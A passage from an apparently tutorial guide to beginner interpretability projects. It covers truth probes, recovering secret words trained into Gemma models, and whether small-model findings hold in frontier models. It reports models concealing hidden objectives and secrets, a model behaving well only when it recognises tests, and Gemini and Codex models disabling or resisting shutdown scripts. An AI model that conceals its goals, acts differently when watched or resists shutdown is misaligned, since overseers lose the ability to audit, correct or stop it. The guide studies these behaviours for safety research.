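The new model is the best choice for a beginner because only one thing changes. The labels are already correct, other people have measured how much the wording reveals, and there are published numbers to compare with. It also takes little computing time. Bürger and colleagues collected activations for about 45,000 statements from an 8-billion-parameter model in under two hours on one graphics card. At that rate, the roughly 3,000 plain and negated city statements would take about eight minutes.

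Someone without a graphics card can use *Tutorial*, an online lesson that supplies saved activations from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, for 7,600 of the statements.

Repeating the basic result would no longer be much of a discovery. *Social Priors* (2026) used the city and translation data to find a truth direction in Qwen3-32B, mainly as a tool for studying another question. On 200 new statements, the direction had an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 in each of 15 models. But at a cut-off that classified only 1% of false statements as true, it typically recognised only half of the true ones. A student could add something by measuring this recognition rate on a few newer models of different sizes, or by finding the layer at which negated statements are no longer scored backwards.

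A student who writes new statements can ask more interesting questions. For example, Marks and Tegmark say that their data can't separate "true" from "commonly believed", but a set of popular misconceptions could. The student then has to make sure that the labels are right and that the model knows the answers, which is harder than it sounds. In the comments on *How well do truth probes generalise*, one reader pointed out that a standard set of misconceptions includes a question about which countries work longer hours than Mexico, and the answer could change from year to year.

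With a new concept, such as certainty, the student also has to decide what counts as an example. If the probe then fails, the cause could be the definition, the statements, the layer, the code or the model, and the student has no earlier result to help narrow it down.

### When the replication fails

Most failed replications by beginners come from bugs, so the first step is to run the same code on a case where the answer is known. *How well do truth probes generalise*, for example, trained about 1,500 probes on Llama 2 13B Chat, covering eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. Before relying on any of them, it checked that their accuracies were close to those in the original papers, including nearly 100% on Marks and Tegmark's data.

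One method, a version of the difference-of-means probe with a correction for correlated features, did so badly on new datasets that the author suspected a bug. But the method did better than the plain version on the data it was trained on, and worse only on other data. Marks replied that he and Tegmark had seen the same thing. This match with earlier results showed that the pattern was a property of the method rather than a mistake.

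If the code reproduces the old result on the old model and fails on the new one, the student has probably found a difference between the models. The student can then question the new model to check whether it has learned the facts. This test isn't conclusive, because Marks and Tegmark found that prompting a model to label the statements worked surprisingly badly.

The test also needs enough statements. With 40, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so a score of 55% could reflect either chance or a modest real effect. With 1,000, it is about 1.6 points, so 55% would clearly be above chance and far below the published figure.

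A failure that survives these checks can be more useful than a success. Levinstein and Herrmann tested someone else's truth probe on statements containing "not" and found that it failed. Marks and Tegmark later followed them in building negated datasets, and Bürger and colleagues then explained the failure with their second direction.

Most students' failures will matter less than that one, but a short write-up with code and controls would still save the next person several days. It might report that "the city probe transfers to translations in this model but not to negated statements before layer 12". The student could then ask what changes at layer 12, which is a more precise question than the one they started with.

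## Finding a secret word that was trained into a model

Repeating a published experiment lets a student check their numbers against someone else's, but it can't settle whether a direction really represents truth, because nobody knows for certain how a model stores truth. Another kind of first project has a known answer. Researchers train something specific into a model, and the student tries to recover it from the activations.

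A well-known example from Neel Nanda's MATS group is *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025), which is based on Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. The researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, each on a different secret word. The words were common and one token long, such as "moon", "smile" and "ship". The training conversations contained hints and wrong guesses but never the word itself, so each copy had to infer its word from the hints. For example, the "moon" model described itself as "a solitary traveler in the night sky".

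### One attempt

A friend can pick one of the 20 copies without telling the student which, so the test is blind. The copies are public. Each has nine billion parameters stored at two bytes apiece, or about 18 GB, so it fits on a 24 GB graphics card. The student types "Give me a hint!" and saves the residual stream at layer 32, about three quarters of the way through the model, for every token of the reply.

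The logit lens then turns each saved vector into probabilities for the next token. Cywiński and colleagues chose layer 32 because the secret word often appeared there. In one reply from the "smile" model, the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote the word. The peaks were often at tokens such as "a" and "the".

To rank the candidates, the student averages each token's probability over the whole reply. Suppose the reply is "It warms a room" and layer 32 gives these probabilities:

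| Candidate | at "It" | at "warms" | at "a" | at "room" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| room | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| smile | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| fire | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| heart | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

"Room" has the highest average, but it appears in the reply. The model avoids saying its secret word, so the student crosses out every token in the reply, which leaves "smile" as the first guess.

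The sparse autoencoder (SAE) version ranks latents by their average activation over the reply. This test is easier than finding an unknown word, because the researchers had already worked out by hand which latent went with each word (latent 9936 for "smile") and counted a hit when that latent ranked high enough. A student who doesn't know the word would have to guess it from the latents' labels.

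### What counts as a hit

The student should decide what counts as a hit before looking at any results, because the rule can change the headline number. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ignore capital letters but require the whole word, so "dancer" doesn't count as "dance". In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) tried a new way of grouping activations on 21 secret-word models. For 17 of them, at least one group had the secret word among its top four tokens. The abstract reports 19 because it also counts the models for "book" and "song", where the top tokens were related words such as "novels" and "musicians". Either figure is fine if the write-up explains it, but a student who sets the rule after seeing "novels" will probably be too generous.

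The number of attempts matters as well. Cywiński and colleagues mainly counted a word as found if at least one of ten prompts produced it:

| Method | Words found | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Trick prompts (average of four kinds) | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the reply with "My secret word is" or similar | 15% | 2% |
| The same after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
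| Another language model guesses from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| SAE, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| SAE, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

Five guesses on each of ten prompts add up to as many as 50 different words. Fifty random picks from the list of 1,000 nouns used for the secret words would include the right one 5% of the time, so 75% is far above chance. The logit lens's lead over the SAE, 15 words to 11, is much less certain. Even if the logit lens found all of the SAE's words plus four more, those four would all go to the same method by chance one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all land the same way.

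With one guess, the logit lens was right on 33 of 200 replies, all from seven of the 20 models. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every reply, about 17 models would have had at least one correct guess. The method worked about half the time for some words and never for the rest, which is a good reason to report the results word by word.

### Guessing from the hints alone

The most successful method in the table was to give the hints to a second language model, which found 19 of the 20 words with one guess per hint and without access to the first model's internals. A student who reported only that the logit lens had found 15 words would give the false impression that reading activations was necessary.

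Cywiński and colleagues play this result down because a model with a hidden objective probably wouldn't give away helpful clues. That's a fair point about harder cases, but on this task the hints are still the baseline. (The paper's main text names Gemma 3 12B as the guesser and its appendix names Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a replication may not match the 95% exactly.)

It is more useful to know whether the activations add anything to the hints. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested this a few months later in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, using newly trained models for "gold", "moon" and "flag". A small guesser, Gemma 3 4B, was right 42% of the time from a hint alone and 84% of the time when it also saw the logit lens's top 100 tokens. When those tokens came from Gemma without the fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 19%. The useful information therefore came from the fine-tuning,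 and any student can copy this control. A stronger guesser would have got more from the hints, though, leaving less for the activations to add.

When the prompts in the same experiment demanded the word outright, the guesser was right only 1% of the time from the replies alone and 4% with the logit lens. A model can refuse such a demand without using its secret word, so the word may not be in the activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, reached only 21% with a model trained to answer questions about activations. A beginner should look for a feature when the model has to use it, which in this case is while it is giving hints.

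### What a planted answer gives a beginner

The main benefit is that the student can check each guess against a known word. In the BERT study, annotators sometimes agreed on a pattern in sentences drawn at random, but here "fire" is clearly wrong if the word is "smile". Feedback is also quick, since 20 models and ten prompts produce only 200 short replies. Bugs are easier to find too, because the student can give the original Gemma a word in the prompt, ask it for a hint, and run the same code. If the logit lens still can't find the word, the code is probably wrong.

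As with the truth probes, the student should choose the layer on separate data, such as five of the words, and report results only for the other 15.

Like the ARENA exercises, a project with a planted answer leaves out some of the hardest decisions. The student knows that there is something to find and that it is a single common word, so they get little practice in deciding what to test.

### Whether planted features are easier to find

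A planted feature may also be stored more simply than one learned in ordinary training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models, including six secret-word models, with the originals. They ran each pair on web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, subtracted the original's average activations over the first few tokens from the fine-tuned model's, and converted the difference into words. Between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the fine-tuning. An AI agent that saw these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent with 50 prompts but no results identified it for 39%. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no such trace.

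They attribute this to overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so a model can predict the examples better by representing that subject all the time. A model trained on the secret word "smile" might represent something like "smile" even while processing a page about tax law, which would make the word unusually easy to find.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data should weaken the trace that training leaves. Minder and colleagues found that even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones weakened it considerably. Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-word data in their second study. They had left the chat out in an earlier draft, and concluded that this had made reading the activations "unrealistically effective".

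Later work suggests that mixing in unrelated data isn't a dependable fix. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless habits, such as steering talk of food towards Italian dishes, in 61 small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the habit harder for activation oracles to identify in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. Identification dropped more when a new model learned the habit from another model's answers. The oracles then identified it 16% of the time, compared with 41% for the models trained directly.

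Planting a feature can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 of these models in *How to train your model organism* and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Fine-tuning had damaged one model so much that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. A student should therefore chat with a planted model before searching it, because the search may fail only because training damaged the model.

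Most of this evidence suggests that planted features are easier to find than natural ones, since more realistic training often lowered the scores. But the difference varies so much with the training method that nobody can convert a success rate on secret-word models into one for ordinary features.

### The auditing game and its successors

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a larger version of this project as an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Szablewski and colleagues recount that teams that didn't know the objective identified it, using SAE latents among other tools.

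*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides harder targets: 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. The training method again affected the difficulty, and models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it.

Researchers can also study concealment that no interpretability researcher planted. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the information. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) turned this behavior into a 90-question test. The test is more realistic than guessing a secret word, but scoring it is much more complicated. The researchers needed more than 1,500 reference facts, and another language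 model to judge each answer, so a beginner would lose the simple score that makes the secret-word project attractive.

### Extensions that fit a week

The quickest extension is to read the activations earlier. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reads them at a single formatting token that marks the start of the model's turn, before the model has written any of its hint. Nobody could guess the word from the text at that point, so a hit has to come from the fine-tuning. Comparing this position with the average over the whole reply takes about a day once the code works.

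A second option tests the overfitting explanation. The student runs each of the 20 models on 100 unrelated paragraphs, subtracts the original Gemma's logit lens probabilities from the model's, and ranks the 20 secret words by the difference. By chance, a model's own word would rank first in about one of the 20 models. If it ranks first in 12, much of what the logit lens finds during the hints may be a trace of the word that is present whatever the text.

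Changing the base model takes longer but needs no training. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used sets of 20 secret-word models built on Qwen2.5 7B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Llama 3.3 70B. The Qwen set is the most practical for one graphics card. The student would have to find a good layer for the new model and could then check whether the same words are difficult in both models.

The failures may be the most interesting cases to study. Rumbelow found no group related to "rock" or "salt" at any layer tested. The student could first ask those two models for an obvious hint. If the "rock" model describes stones, it has learned its word and the problem is in reading it out. The student could then check which words rank highest instead, since "rock" can also mean a kind of music or a movement, and the probability may be split among words for all three meanings.

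Training a new secret into a model, such as a word that takes two tokens, is better left for a second project. The fine-tuning needs only a few hundred conversations, but the student also has to check that the model learned the secret, conceals it and still chats normally. This could easily take the whole week, leaving no time for the search.

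## Whether findings in small models hold in frontier models

The secret-word models, like most of the models in these projects, fit on one graphics card. Frontier models are much larger, and the companies that own them seldom release the weights. A student with a careful result from a small model therefore has to judge how far it applies to other models.

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, that fires on the word "return" in Go programs but not in other programming languages. The student might hope to carry over to a frontier model the feature ("this is Go code"), the method that located it, or the skill gained from the search. A frontier model that writes good Go almost certainly represents the feature somehow, but it may spread the feature over many neurons, in which case a search for a single neuron would fail.

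Few people dispute that research skills learned on small models carry over to frontier models. Most of the disagreement is about whether features and methods do. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) is critical of small models, yet it reports that the skills, tools and tastes of interpretability researchers transfer well to other safety problems. The team was judging its own abilities, but the claim is plausible, since choosing an experimental control is much the same for a model of any size.

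### Roughly the same architecture

Neel Nanda opened his December 2022 list of open problems with a case for studying toy language models of one to four layers. Like the largest models, toy models are transformers that learn by predicting the next token, so both should solve some problems in similar ways. Some structures found in tiny models had already turned up in bigger ones, and a researcher can check an explanation of a tiny model far more thoroughly than one of a large model.

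The similarity in architecture was closer in 2022 than it is now. A GPT-2 neuron has one set of input weights, and its activation is hardly ever far below zero. Llama, Qwen and most other current open models use neurons with two sets:

Act(*w*_gate · *r*) × (*w*_in · *r*)

The first factor works as a gate. When it is near zero, the neuron contributes almost nothing. When the gate is open, the second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can either add *w*_out to the residual stream or subtract it.

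*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron in layer 28 promotes the token "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. Its gate opens only when the second factor is negative, so its strong activations are negative. A student who copied the GPT-2 XL procedure and kept only the 20 highest activations would be reading passages on which this neuron does very little. Keeping the 20 lowest as well solves the problem, but the student could not have learned to do this from the GPT-2 results.

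Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which split each MLP block into "experts" and use a router to send each token to a few of them. Neurons in these models can look unusually selective. The pseudonymous team inneratom-ai tested this in two such models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (November 2026), sorting the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from measuring each neuron on tokens that were already alike, so a comparison with GPT-2's neurons would be misleading.

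### Structures that recur

The best-known structure to recur across models is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text. If "Harrow Lane" appeared earlier in the text and "Harrow" appears again, the head attends to the word that followed it last time and raises the score of "Lane". Anthropic researchers described induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP blocks in December 2021 and reported them in much larger models in March 2022.

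*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, explores whether induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text in front of it. The paper presents causal evidence for this in small models without MLP blocks, but mostly correlational evidence in larger ones. The evidence that large models contain induction heads is therefore stronger than the evidence that these heads account for most of their in-context learning.

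The discovery was also useful outside transformers. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts credits it with leading to better state space models, a rival architecture. This is good evidence that a finding from a tiny model can matter elsewhere.

Induction heads are better evidence that a small-model finding can hold in frontier models than that such findings usually do. Almost all text contains repetition, so every language model benefits from handling it, and people cite induction heads so often partly because there are few other examples as good. Estimating how often small-model findings recur would also require knowing about the failures, which researchers rarely publish.

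"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared every neuron across five models that differed only in their random seeds. It looked for neurons that activated on the same inputs in all five models over 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% did, depending on the kind of model.

The models shared their size, architecture and training text, which makes this about the easiest kind of transfer, yet at least 95% of the neurons had no counterpart in the other models. A student's neuron is more likely to recur if it passed careful tests, because the neurons that recurred usually had a clear meaning. The other models may also represent the same feature with a combination of neurons, so a student who wants to know whether a feature recurs should train a new probe on the second model before looking for a matching neuron.

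A matching latent also doesn't always show that two trained models learned the same thing. They may share a latent for the word "papers" only because both received that word as input. Checking for the same latent in a copy with random weights would reveal this.

### What changes as models grow

Gurnee and colleagues compared seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed each for more than 100 features, including programming languages, parts of speech and people's occupations. Each probe could use at most *k* neurons from one layer, with *k* ranging from 256 down to 1. If a probe with one neuron does nearly as well as a probe with 256, that neuron carries most of what the layer represents about the feature.

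On average, features took up fewer neurons in the larger models. Features for programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew, but those for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some very simple features of the text were most concentrated in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models learn rarer features and split common ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. A student who moved a single-neuron probe for capitals to the larger model would see its score fall. They might conclude that the larger model lacks the feature, when it represents capitals in more detail. Allowing the probe five or ten neurons would help to show whether the feature is missing or split.

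The effects of ablation change even more with model size. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the 70-million-parameter model's loss (its prediction error) on French text by 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 44 times as many neurons (524,000 compared with 12,000). These figures come from only one neuron in each model, so the close match between the two ratios may be luck.

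A beginner should still expect ablation effects to shrink as models get larger, which makes them harder to detect. If results vary as much between passages as they did in the small model, detecting an effect 40 times smaller takes 40², or 1,600, times as many passages. A 50-passage test that detected the effect in the small model could easily miss it in the large one, even if the neuron has the same function in both.

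inneratom-ai found a related pattern in current models. The team tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. On each token, it kept only the most strongly activated neurons and set the rest to zero, then worked out how many it had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. These are the results for the four families of ordinary models, without experts:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
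|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in every family, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number needed rose because larger models have so many more neurons. The direction of the trend was therefore the same across families, but the rate differed. For each doubling in parameters, the number of neurons needed grew by about 58% in Gemma 3 and only 18% in Granite.

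Small models are easier to check thoroughly than large ones, but even the smallest Gemma 3 is too large to explain entirely by hand. At one minute per neuron, a person would need about six working weeks to read the 14,000 neurons it uses on a single token, and more than two years to read those used by the largest. A student can still thoroughly check one narrow claim about the small model.

### Whether large models are easier to read

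Small models can also make large ones look harder to understand than they are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had drawn a false general lesson from its early test cases, most importantly InceptionV1, an old image model in which researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that later improvements in architecture make 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. On this view, much of what looked like superposition was caused by InceptionV1's old design.

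Cammarata reached similar conclusions about language models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning, compared with the 1.7% that OpenAI could interpret in 2023. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so each of Qwen's gated neurons has two.

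The three percentages measure different things, so they don't show that larger models are easier to read. The first two come from the same model, so size can't explain the difference between them. The 2023 figure counts neurons whose GPT-4 label accounted for more than half of their variation, a much stricter standard than having one main meaning. thezvi also warns in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not like-for-like.

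The 70% figure is a share of neurons, while the 90% figure is a share of poles. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main function in only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and those two functions could still be unrelated.

Other work from November 2026 partly supports the essay. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons in Llama 3.1 8B added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add unrelated concepts on different occasions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

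But their sparsity figures come from one mixture-of-experts model. They kept 7.8% of the neurons in the experts chosen for each token and left unchanged another expert that is always active. inneratom-ai counted that expert too and got about 18%.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes Nanda as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined "a single meaning" too loosely, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. His criticism applies to any comparison in which the standard can change between models.

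A student could make a fairer comparison on a small scale. They might draw 30 neurons at random from each of five Qwen3 models of different sizes, have the same language model label each pole of every neuron, and test every label on the same number of matching and near-miss passages. If labels fail less often in the larger models, that supports the claim that large models have narrower neurons. With 30 neurons per model, the student could detect a drop in the failure rate from 50% to 15%, but probably not one from 20% to 10%.

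### Which methods moved up

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the clearest case of a method that researchers scaled up from a tiny model. Anthropic's 2023 study used a one-layer model with 512 neurons. In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. According to Google DeepMind, the method still worked when applied to frontier models.

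Training the SAEs successfully did not show that they had found the models' features. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Google DeepMind reports that larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones left in the reconstruction error, so the error is not just noise.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the disappointment that followed. A latent that had seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection. The early studies lacked both large models and demanding tests, but researchers could have found some of these problems in small models, since absorption and weak results compared with linear probes appeared in models that run on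 a single GPU.

Steering transferred to frontier models more successfully. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for "this is a test" while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

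This is essentially the subtraction from the happiness exercise in GPT-2 Small, and it has the same possible flaw. The direction might represent misbehaviour as well as testing, in which case adding or removing it could directly cause the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but lists it as something to check. A student who has learned to match prompts by topic could begin the check that way.

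One success and one disappointment don't establish a rule, but there is a reason to expect simple methods to transfer better to frontier models. Each extra component adds a setting to choose and another place for bugs, and mistakes cost more when every run is expensive.

### What small models lack

Some features can't be studied in small models because the behaviour they relate to doesn't occur there. Google DeepMind notes that before 2025 researchers had seen little behaviour that depended on a model recognising a test. GPT-2 Small has no such behaviour, which rules it out for studying evaluation awareness but not for studying how models represent French or Python.

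Researchers can also train a behaviour into an open model before it would arise naturally, and Google DeepMind cites a study that did this for evaluation awareness. As with the secret-word models, though, a planted feature may be much easier to find than a natural one.

Most tools that beginners learn were designed to study a single step of prediction, but reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, and sampling makes each attempt different. A patching experiment on one token may show what affects the next token but very little about what affects the final answer.

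Reasoning training may build largely on abilities the base model already has. In a project supervised by the Google DeepMind team, Venhoff and Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model, token by token. The big differences came mostly at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. Once "Wait" was in the text, the base model could continue fairly well by itself.

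They then had the base model write the answers. The reasoning model determined when to backtrack, and a steering vector made the base model do so. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. In this case, reasoning training seems to have taught the model when to use an ability it already had. Features from a base model may therefore survive such training better than explanations of the model's behaviour.

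The last common objection is that tasks in small models are too artificial. Google DeepMind does not list toy models, or tiny ones such as GPT-2 Small, among its good default settings for research, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. It accepts that projects on these models can be great, but holds them to a higher standard.

A finding in one frontier model may not hold in others either. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems. The team read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. But in follow-up work by Palisade, an AI safety organisation, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer prompt,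 so the same explanation didn't cover them.

### The pragmatic and ambitious positions

Nanda argued for toy models in 2022, but by September 2025 he counted research on them among the field's past fads. That December, the team he leads said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and now preferred problems that matter for the safety of future AI.

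It asks researchers to measure progress with a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for the real goal. A proxy task is useful if succeeding at it would make you believe you had made progress on that goal. Predicting which change to a prompt will stop a bad behaviour meets this standard. Lowering an SAE's reconstruction error does not, because nobody knows what a lower error implies about what the SAE can do.

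The team also separates insights about a model from evidence about methods. An insight about a model that is far from future systems is seldom useful in itself, but the project may show which methods work. For example, the team's discovery of latents for whether a model recognises a person or place mattered more as evidence that SAEs can find unexpected concepts than for what it showed about hallucination. Showing that a method works is a demanding standard for a small-model project, because it requires baselines.

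Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued the opposing case that month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written as a personal opinion. Gao compares pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. The fix may stop working at any time because nobody knows why it worked. Future AI may look very different from current models, so an explanation of why a method works should outlast the method's success on today's models.

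Gao's approach starts with small models trained from scratch to have few connections. A well-known 2022 explanation of how GPT-2 Small chooses a name involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLP blocks. Gao's models handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

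Gao concedes that this method can't scale to frontier models. The hope is that building an interpretable model on the level of GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build one on the level of GPT-2, and so on. This is the strongest case for small models because it needs only the lessons to carry over, not the particular circuits. But nobody has completed the first step yet, and Gao adds that every current method scores zero on the strictest available tests.

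A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding was possible even in principle, since a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter also named a practical obstacle, self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one. Another commenter worried about the pragmatic approach, because developers who use a readable signal to correct a model also reward it for hiding what the signal detects. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

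Critics of the pragmatic turn also object to choosing research by its expected payoff. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and says its members disagree about how much of it there should be. It claims only that the field already has too much, though it admits that this is hard to measure. The comparison with Newton and Darwin also leaves out everyone whose curiosity led nowhere.

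Anthropic's team has since moved in Google DeepMind's direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now gave less attention to its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks, and more to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its text may reveal less. That makes it more urgent to read activations in the models people use.

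These positions mostly concern what experienced researchers should do over years of work, so a beginner with two weeks doesn't have to choose between them. As a compromise, Google DeepMind often advises early-stage researchers to start in a setting that resembles future systems, set a tentative proxy task, explore for a few days, and then reconsider the task. A beginner following Gao's approach could try to explain one small circuit completely.

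### Mid-sized models and hosted access

A student can avoid much of the dispute by working on a small model and then repeating the final test on larger ones. Repeating the test takes much less work than the original search because the passages, predictions and code already exist.

Gemma 3 is convenient for this because its models range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the largest takes 54 GB and fits on an 80 GB data-centre card, which costs a few dollars an hour to rent. Even at the speed assumed earlier for GPT-2 XL, processing a million tokens would take about half an hour. The student would have to choose the layer again for each model size, using separate passages, because layer 12 is near the end of one model and near the middle of another.

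Repeating the test on a Qwen or Llama model of similar size shows whether the result is specific to one model family. In one comparison, for example, truth probes transferred less well to negated statements as models got larger, but in another they transferred better, so a student who had tested only two models could have reported either trend.

Open models are now close to the frontier in ability. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a slightly different comparison, putting the gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12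 months in general. All three estimates measure what models can do, not how similar they are inside.

For a beginner, size is a bigger obstacle than the delay. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, which would fill 25 of those 80 GB cards. Hosted services solve this for some models, but the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on NDIF dates from 2024 and is no longer current. A student could sensibly use such a service for one planned experiment at the end of a project, since exploring is faster on a model they control.

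Closed models can be tested only indirectly, through the text they produce. Suppose a student finds that a small model's feature for numbers that count people depends on a noun in the previous sentence, and that the model makes mistakes when the noun is further back. The student can try the same sentences on a frontier model. If it makes no such mistakes, it doesn't share the small model's weakness. The same mistakes would be only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because different mechanisms can fail on the same hard sentences.

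### What a student can claim

The wording of a claim should match the models tested:

| What the student tested | A claim the evidence could support |
|---|---|
| One neuron in Pythia 1B, on new text | In Pythia 1B, this neuron fires on "return" in Go code and rarely in other languages |
| Fresh probes in all seven Pythia sizes | Pythia models represent Go code, and from a certain size one neuron is enough to detect it |
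| The same test in several families | Open models in this size range often have a neuron for Go code |
| Prompts to a closed model | The model distinguishes Go from similar languages; how it does so is unknown |

Even several successes support only a modest generalisation. Suppose a student finds a particular kind of neuron in all seven models tested. If 35% of all such models lacked it, seven successes would still happen about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05), so the student can't rule out that a third of models are exceptions. The seven Pythia models provide even less evidence, because they share their training text and most of their design. A frontier model is also not a random draw from the models the student could have tested.

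Generalizing measurements to larger models requires more care than generalizing the existence of a feature. The best layer, the activation cut-off, the size of an ablation effect and the number of neurons involved are all specific to the model in which the student measured them. The student can reasonably predict that larger models will also represent Go code, if the write-up labels this as a prediction. The student can also state what would count against it, such as a probe on Gemma 3 27B that does no better than a simple count of words.

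Beginners most often overreach in the title. "A neuron for Go code in Pythia 1B" is accurate, and readers can see from it where to look. To justify the title "How language models recognise programming languages", a project would need to cover several model families and several programming languages, with some evidence that the models use the neurons.
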